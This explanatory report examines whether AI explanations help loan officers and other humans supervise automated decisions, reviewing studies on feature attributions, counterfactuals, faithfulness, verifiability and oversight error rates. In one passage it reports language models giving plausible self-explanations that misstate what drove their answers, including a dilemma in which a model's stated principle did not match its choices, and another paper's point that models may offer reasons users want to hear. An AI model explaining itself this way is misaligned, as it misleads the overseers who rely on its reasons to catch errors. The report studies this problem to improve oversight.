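Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this one has three properties. The contributions add up to the model's score, and a missing fact contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before in every combination with other facts, its contribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. The proof is a good reason to call the division fair, but it does not address whether seeing the contributions helps a loan officer make better decisions.

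"No information" is also difficult to put into practice because most credit models can't run with an empty field, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. A common shortcut is to treat the facts as independent of each other. But income and mortgage payments are related, so the software may score an imaginary person who earns €1,200 a month and pays €2,500 a month on a mortgage. That score then affects the explanation of a real applicant's score.

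Even exact Shapley values show only how much each input changed the model's output. Suppose the credit history in the example belongs to another customer with the same name. The bank is about to lend money based on the wrong person's record, but an officer can't discover this by checking the arithmetic, because the history did add 0.15 and the sum is correct.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

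A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the result, ideally the smallest one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted her if she earned £45,000. They intended the explanation more for the applicant than for the lender's staff. It is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change before she applies again.

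Companies can produce such a statement without revealing the model's inner workings, so it appeals to those with trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues propose providing one after every automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a human took part.

A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, which is often not true in practice. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also resets her time in the job, which may lead to another refusal. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and combining changes where this is more realistic. The applicant can't act on some true counterfactuals, such as "if you were ten years older", although a lawyer looking into age discrimination would find that one useful.

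Explanations that show similar past cases suit people who already think in precedents, as many loan officers do. Their weakness is that somebody has to define "similar". If the software searches using the couple's outdated record of eight months' employment, it will find people who really had just started a job. The officer then sees three sensible refusals, so refusing the couple looks sensible too.

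### When a sensible explanation misdescribes the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often confusing the two, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Suppose the model marked the couple down mainly for their postcode, but the screen shows "high level of existing debt" as the reason. The officer looks up the debt, finds that it is high, and confirms the refusal, but she has checked a reason the model did not use.

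An explanation that is faithful but implausible can be much more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. These reasons were so implausible that a developer could tell the program would not be as accurate on other messages.

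An explanation can even predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, the software in the Loomis case that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't use it. The approximation therefore could not show which facts COMPAS used, though COMPAS may still be unfair.

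A bank can't tell whether its explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning by asking its officers. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

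The bank can test the explanation more directly by replacing the fact it ranks highest, the couple's employment history, with a typical value and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the explanation was probably wrong about the model, although the score may also hold steady because another fact carries much the same information. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by task and type of case, since any simplification of a complex model leaves something out. The bank would therefore test explanations for self-employed and salaried applicants separately.

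### Models that people can read directly

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, but Rudin writes that there is often no significant difference when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised facts. A model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those, more than half of defendants would have at least one error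 in their file.

In her work on New York City's power grid, competing methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved predictions more than any change of method.

She also argues that supervisors may not know what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not count how serious the current crime is, so judges must consider that themselves, although many may not know it is missing. A loan officer has the same difficulty when an applicant shows her a signed contract for a better job. A readable scoring rule lets the officer see whether the model has already counted the new job.

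Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications. She accepts that, for photographs and free text, complex models have big advantages and interpretability is hard even to define. Interpretable models also face a commercial obstacle, because a software company can't easily charge for each use of three short rules.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested like any other. Researchers once treated attention, the part of a language model that shows which words it gives weight to, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Similarly, a person can read every term in a 200-term scoring rule without understanding the rule as a whole.

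### Explanations written by a language model

Language models now write explanations that are easier to read than a list of weights. A bank could use one to explain its credit model's result, but that explanation may be convincing without matching what the credit model computed. Alternatively, the bank could have a language model assess the application and explain its own answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such self-explanations with 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and gave its reasons. A second AI model then predicted what the first would answer if one or two facts were different, once without seeing the reasons and once with them. Faithful reasons should make the prediction easier.

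They did. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more informative than those other models wrote for it, even when the other models were stronger. This counts against the bank's first option, the separate writer.

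Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation was a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

In a task about predicting people's income, misleading explanations were about 40% more common when the altered fact was education, but no more common when it was sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe complicated reasoning and were not hiding social bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)* gives a reason to be less confident in that conclusion. It looked for factors that changed language models' decisions without appearing in their written reasoning, using hiring, university admissions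 and 2,500 invented loan applications, and found some in hiring.

Newer models have replaced the ones Mayne and colleagues tested. But the larger commercial models in their study were not clearly more faithful than the smaller ones, so a bank should not assume that an upgrade solves the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about self-explanations in general, arguing that asking for reasons may change the decision and that a model may give the reasons a user would like to hear. A model can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again.

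### Do explanations improve decisions?

A faithful explanation may not change the officer's decisions. To find out whether explanations help, researchers pool the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. They usually report a standardised effect, written *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

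The best-known pooled result comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference.

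Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show that people and AI together can be more or less accurate than the AI alone. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. A bank whose officers are worse than the software at predicting repayment should not expect explanations to make them good at judging the software's predictions.

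Haag's meta-analysis examines explanations more directly. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, in which separate groups of people chose between fixed options, and makes two comparisons.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect on correct decisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

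Comparing officers who see a recommendation and its explanation with those who work alone does not show whether the explanation helps. Suppose officers decide 70 files in 100 correctly on their own, 80 when they see a recommendation, and 80 when they see a recommendation with reasons. The recommendation alone accounts for all ten extra correct decisions, but without the group that saw only the recommendation, researchers would credit them to "explainable AI".

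The comparison with plain AI advice shows the effect of the explanation alone, which is tiny. If officers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one person to the next, an effect of 0.09 means about nine more correct decisions in 1,000.

Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles, also found an effect of 0.07 that was not statistically distinguishable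 from zero.

No type of explanation did significantly better than the others in Haag's data. The estimates were 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Most of the studies used post hoc methods, so the results can't show whether Rudin's readable models would do better.

An average effect near zero can hide benefits in some settings and harm in others. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations had a reliable benefit in spotting deceptive texts, a task people did badly without help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*,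 people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations. An explanation that points to an applicant's debt may help experienced loan officers less, because they already know that debt is a bad sign.

Most of this evidence predates today's language models. Vaccaro and her colleagues have since built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and pool new experiments on generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

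This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. That is the most encouraging pooled result for explanations so far, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for future experiments. Individual studies also don't establish where such gains come from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

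### Feedback may matter more than the explanation

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the poor results are partly due to the experiments themselves. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had any chance to learn. In a typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback, telling participants the correct answer after each case.

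The reanalysis compares the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone. The combination did worse when people got explanations but no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and better when they got both (*g* = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations plausibly give people something to learn from, but only if they also find out when the AI was wrong. After enough files with known answers, an officer might notice that "short employment history" often comes from an old record.

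The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and their average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this. In a May 2026 preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, they wrote that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn from feedback, but they changed "only" to "mainly" in the published version.

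In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had concluded instead, from the same papers, that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI. An experiment could help settle the disagreement by giving four groups of officers the same files, one group with explanations, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither.

Loan officers can't rely on experience to learn when the system is wrong, because the bank finds out only years later whether a borrower repaid, and if it refuses the couple, it will never find out whether they would have. The bank can provide the missing feedback by giving officers old files in which it has since found errors and having them decide each one before showing them the answer. This resembles the training on real failures that the EDPS recommends, with explanations as part of the exercise.

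### Which explanation for whom

Since the pooled studies do not favour any type of explanation, the choice should depend on what the user has to do with it.

Developers look for faults in the model, so above all they need explanations that are faithful to it, even if these are technical. Feature weights suit developers, who can compute them for thousands of files and look for reasons that make no sense. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical model whose data linked patients' identification numbers to their diagnoses. The model's accuracy looked good, but a list of weights would have shown the identification number among its reasons. Before spending much on such tools, developers should build a readable model and measure how much accuracy they would lose by using it.

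The loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether one recommendation is right. For her, "short employment history: −0.20" is less useful than "8 months in current job, from a record last updated five years ago", because the second shows her what to compare with the payslips. A counterfactual can also help her decide what to check by showing which single fact the result depends on. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests watching how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

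The bank should also compare giving the officer an explanation with asking her to judge the file before she sees the score. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a method that combined independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while combining the judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. The method did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

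The couple need an explanation they can act on or dispute. A counterfactual provides this best if it also states the time in the current job that the system recorded, here eight months. They know better than anyone at the bank that one of them has worked there for six years, so they can spot the error. A Shapley value of −0.20 for employment would leave them wondering whether six years was too short. If a language model writes the letter, an employee should check its reasons and figures against the system's log before it goes out.

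## Helping users check a decision before they accept it

A loan officer can understand exactly why the system recommends "refuse" and still not know whether refusing is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the main reason explanations have done so little to improve people's decisions, since an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer.

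### Mazes and credit scores

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, so she only has to solve the mazes the AI got wrong. She and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take an extremely long time to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check.

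The officer can't check a credit score this way. The officer may see that a short employment history lowered the score by 0.20, but the score is a forecast of whether the couple will repay, and nobody knows that on the day of the decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical in every field. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, which the officer could not have predicted from the applications.

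Most cases lie between these two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route would still help, because it saves most of the work. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they expect a route to one exit to be little use, since the user has nothing to compare it with. A check can also expose an error without showing what the right answer is. A line through a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong, but the maze may have another way out. An outdated employment record proves that the couple's score is based on false information, but they might still be a poor risk with the correct record. The officer has to correct the record and run the score again.

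To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. By their count, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw recommendations with a confidence score and no explanation. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

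On this view, whether an explanation faithfully describes the model matters little for a single decision. An officer who can confirm the answer from a payslip doesn't need to know how the model reached it. Developers still need to know, and Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, leaving out debugging and audits.

The bank can apply the argument by separating the forecast from the facts behind it. The officer can check facts such as "eight months in current job" and "€14,000 of existing debt", though not the forecast "will not repay", so a dated record is more useful to her than a list of weights.

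### When a check is worth its cost

Even an easy check takes time. Suppose a wrong decision costs €400, and a check costs €4 of an officer's time, catches 70% of errors and never overturns a correct recommendation. If the system is wrong on 5% of files, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.70 × €400 = €14 per file, before subtracting the €4 for the check.

| Error rate | Cost of a check | Saving per file | Net result |
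|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €4 | €14.00 | €10.00 gained |
| 1% | €4 | €2.80 | €1.20 lost |
| 1% | €2 | €2.80 | €0.80 gained |

Checking saves money when the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors caught and the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the check. With a €4 check, the break-even error rate is about 1.4%. If a supplier cuts its model's error rate from 5% to 1%, the officer therefore no longer has a financial reason to check. If she stops, ten wrong recommendations in every 1,000 will go through. The bank can make checking worthwhile again by halving the cost of a check, for instance by showing the payslip next to the employment record.

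The result depends on whose losses the €400 includes. The officer spends time on the check, but much of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on the couple. If the bank counts only the interest it loses, checking may look wasteful at almost any error rate. A bank that wants its AI to serve people has to count the applicants' loss as well.

Some files can also be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. For example, a bank might have 1,000 files with ten errors, six of them among the 60 files with old employment records. Checking those 60 costs €240 and saves €1,680, while checking the other 940 costs €3,760 and saves only €1,120. The bank should check every file with an old record and could sample the rest.

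Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

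The first study used mazes of three sizes. In the small and medium ones, the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, people with the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in the medium mazes too. They explain the pattern by arguing that a small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, while in a large one the route saves a lot of work.

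In the second study, some participants were given the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of as a line. They accepted more wrong exits in the medium and large mazes, although the words contained the same information. This is the most useful of the five studies for the bank. A paragraph about job stability is like the written directions, because the officer has to turn it back into facts before she can check anything.

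Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But if software can detect that a route crosses a wall, it can reject the route without human review.

Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated most of these effects with a statistical model, so the results are better evidence that easier checks help than of how many bad loans a bank would avoid.

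### Making people stop and think

Designers can also make a check harder to skip without changing the effort it takes. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick response so that the user has to think, as a checklist does for a pilot. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions in a task with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

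One forcing design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The results cover 199 people.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
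|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's suggestions more than tripled the share of its errors that they corrected, but people who never saw the suggestions still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy did not rise because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, people also followed the AI less often when it was right.

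The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a bank can't use the experiment to choose among them. They do differ in the burden they impose. A 30-second delay, for example, adds more than 17 minutes a day for an officer with 35 files. Explanations with the confidence percentage did no better than explanations alone.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations, with averages of 2.95 and 2.64 out of 5. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people corrected the most AI errors with the systems they liked and trusted least. A bank that lets its officers vote on a new screen could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

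Forcing also helped some people more than others. People who enjoy demanding mental work improved both at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong and at choosing the best replacement. Others showed a clear improvement only in finding the ingredient. Those who gained most from forcing were also the ones who liked it less than the simple explanations.

### What later studies found

More recent experiments give less reason to rely on asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Everyone recorded a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Their first choices were right 65.5% of the time and their final choices 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

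When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Explanations in full sentences were especially persuasive to people without experience of AI. They switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 51% and 37% for people with experience. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are better treated as leads for further research.

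The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the incorrect answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Deciding first may therefore prompt an officer to look again when she and the system disagree, but it does little when they have made the same mistake.

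*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations of AI advice on loan applications. The 306 participants each judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, either on a dashboard or by chatting with an assistant.

| Interface | Average time in the study | Correct final decisions | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
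|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 22 min | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard of explanations | 34 min | 65% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 52 min | 67% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 26% |
| Chat with a language model | 62 min | 63% | 11% |

None of the differences in correct final decisions was statistically significant. However, explanations made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and this effect was significantly stronger with the language-model chat than with the dashboard. The chat ran on GPT-4, now an old model, but a newer model that writes more persuasively would not necessarily solve the problem.

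People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than those who saw only its recommendation. According to the abstract, the chat also led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference. Among the groups given explanations, users of the language-model chat were the worst at identifying which facts had mattered most to the AI. People who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it more. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

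Another reason follows from the verifiability argument. Participants had eleven facts about each applicant and no documents to check them against. They could ask the assistant how income affected the score, but not whether the income figure was true. An hour of conversation could therefore make the recommendation more convincing without giving them a way to check it.

The chat about the user's own reasons drew on a proposal called evaluative AI, in which software presents evidence for and against a person's view instead of recommending an answer. The chat compared the facts people had relied on with those that influenced the model, and it did no better than the ordinary scripted chat. This only partly tested the proposal, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation.

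A system could also ask questions instead of giving an answer. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the AI withhold its choice, ask users to explain their own decision and help them analyse it, but they have not tested this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a milder approach, adding questions to an AI's work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no questions.

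People who answered the questions about assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group without questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers found lower odds of a correct assessment with the assumptions questions than with none. In the abstract, Ghosh and colleagues still recommend the assumptions questions as the best way to reduce over-reliance. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although that group missed the most errors.

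Confidence displays have a different weakness, in that people may believe them whether or not they are accurate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, correct answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the confidence level shown affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct.

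People also disagree about what confidence means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A bank that displays "85% confident" should say what the 85% refers to and test whether the system is right that often.

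### Checking what a language model writes

Language models add to the officer's work because they produce statements as well as scores. A model that summarises loan files for the bank might write that an applicant "has been in her current job for eight months". The usual way to let the officer check such a statement is to link it to a source.

Kim and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people then answered correctly.

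| What came with the AI's answer | People were right when the AI was right | People were right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, though people still accepted most of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. People also took longer when they had sources. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, they spent 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 minutes without.

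Links can help directly only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. Only 45 opened a source on all four questions that included sources. Some participants said that just having sources made an answer more credible. In a later user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Users remained highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

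People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 96% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time. Both results can be true, since "some of the time" might mean one answer in ten. A bank should therefore check whether officers open the documents, not just ask them whether they do.

Conversation logs may also show whether users check a chatbot's answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines 489,283 exchanges with chatbots and distinguishes users who ask where a claim comes from, users who dispute it and users who carry on. But the log would look the same whether a user opened the original document in another window or accepted the answer without reading it.

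Quoting the relevant passage next to a claim makes the claim easier to check. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links because they could see which part of the source supported the answer. *HoT* (2025) tested a similar idea by highlighting the facts that a language model's reasoning drew on. With the highlights, users took nearly 25% less time to judge whether an answer was right. Faster checking helps only if people still reject wrong answers, and *HoT* refers to research in which misleading citations led users to trust them.

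People can sometimes spot a wrong AI answer without an outside source because its explanation contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Most people still missed or ignored such contradictions, but they were right 30% of the time when a wrong answer came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent.

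A computer could have caught it by dividing 213 by 430, which gives just under 50%. This is an executable check, one that software can run and that has a definite result. A bank's software could recalculate the couple's ratio of debt to income, or search the payslip for the exact words that a summary claims to quote. These user studies did not test such checks, but the argument for them is the same as for the maze, since software can confirm the answer with less effort than a person needs to work it out. The checks cover only what someone has thought to specify, so recalculating the ratio would not reveal that the income figure was wrong.

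Asking the AI to check itself helps users less than looking at sources. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people asked ChatGPT questions and then used follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

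### Choosing a check by the evidence available

Before designing a screen, the bank can ask what evidence would confirm or refute each statement behind a recommendation, and whether that evidence exists on the day of the decision.

1. If software can settle it, let software do so before an officer sees the file. This covers arithmetic, missing fields, expired records and quotations that don't match their source. The system should hold back a recommendation that fails, because a warning beside it is easy to ignore.
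2. If a document in the file can settle it, show the relevant passage next to the statement, with the date and a way to open the original. Ask the officer to enter the figure she finds there before she sees the system's figure. She can't do that by clicking "accept", though it takes longer, so the bank should reserve it for facts that could change the result.
3. If the evidence exists but the bank doesn't have it, ask for it. A call to an employer costs far more than a glance at a payslip, so it makes most sense for refusals that depend on a single doubtful fact. The applicants are often the cheapest source.
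4. If only the future can settle it, don't present an explanation as a check. Fok and Weld would have the officer follow whichever of the two, herself or the system, is likely to do better on that kind of case. This requires a record of how both have performed. She can also write down her own view before she sees the score, which gives her a reason to look again if they differ.
5. If nothing could settle it, remove it. A language model's remark that an applicant "seems financially unstable" can influence an officer without giving her anything to verify.

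In the couple's case, the software would detect that their employment record is five years old and hold back the recommendation. The officer would read the start date on the payslip, correct the length of employment from eight months to six years and run the score again. If the system still recommended refusal, she would know that the employment record was no longer the reason. She would then check the debt figure against their bank statements. That would leave a forecast that neither she nor the system could verify.

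## Measuring whether supervision works

An officer with a good screen, enough time and the power to override can still let errors through or overrule recommendations that were right. A bank that wants to know whether its supervision helps has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Supervision as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses supervision with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. Here the signal is an AI error. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same way, as gathering evidence of a problem until there is enough to justify stepping in.

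Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor reviews all 1,000, catches 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct decisions.

| | She overrides | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong (100) | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| The AI is right (900) | 90 false alarms | 810 correct acceptances |

When a decision has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a correct one introduces an error. The supervisor overrides 60 of the AI's 100 wrong outputs and 90 of its 900 correct ones, so 130 decisions end up wrong instead of 100. She is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, which is far better than guessing. But she still adds more errors than she removes, because the AI produces nine correct outputs for every wrong one.

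Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the supervisor's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. She corrects a share *h* × *e* of all decisions and spoils a share *f* × (1 − *e*), so she reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

h × e > f × (1 − e), which is the same as h / f > (1 − e) / e

| AI's error rate | Hit rate must exceed false-alarm rate by a factor of | Wrong decisions in 1,000, AI alone | With this supervisor |
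|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 300 | 190 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 130 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 | 106 |

This supervisor helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If a bank buys a more accurate model and changes nothing else, the supervisor can therefore start to do more harm than good.

Real hit rates can be well below 60%. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them. At a 10% error rate, a supervisor who catches 40% of errors must keep false alarms below about 4.4% to do more good than harm. The condition is stricter for decisions with more than two options, because a supervisor who spots a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

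### Skill and threshold

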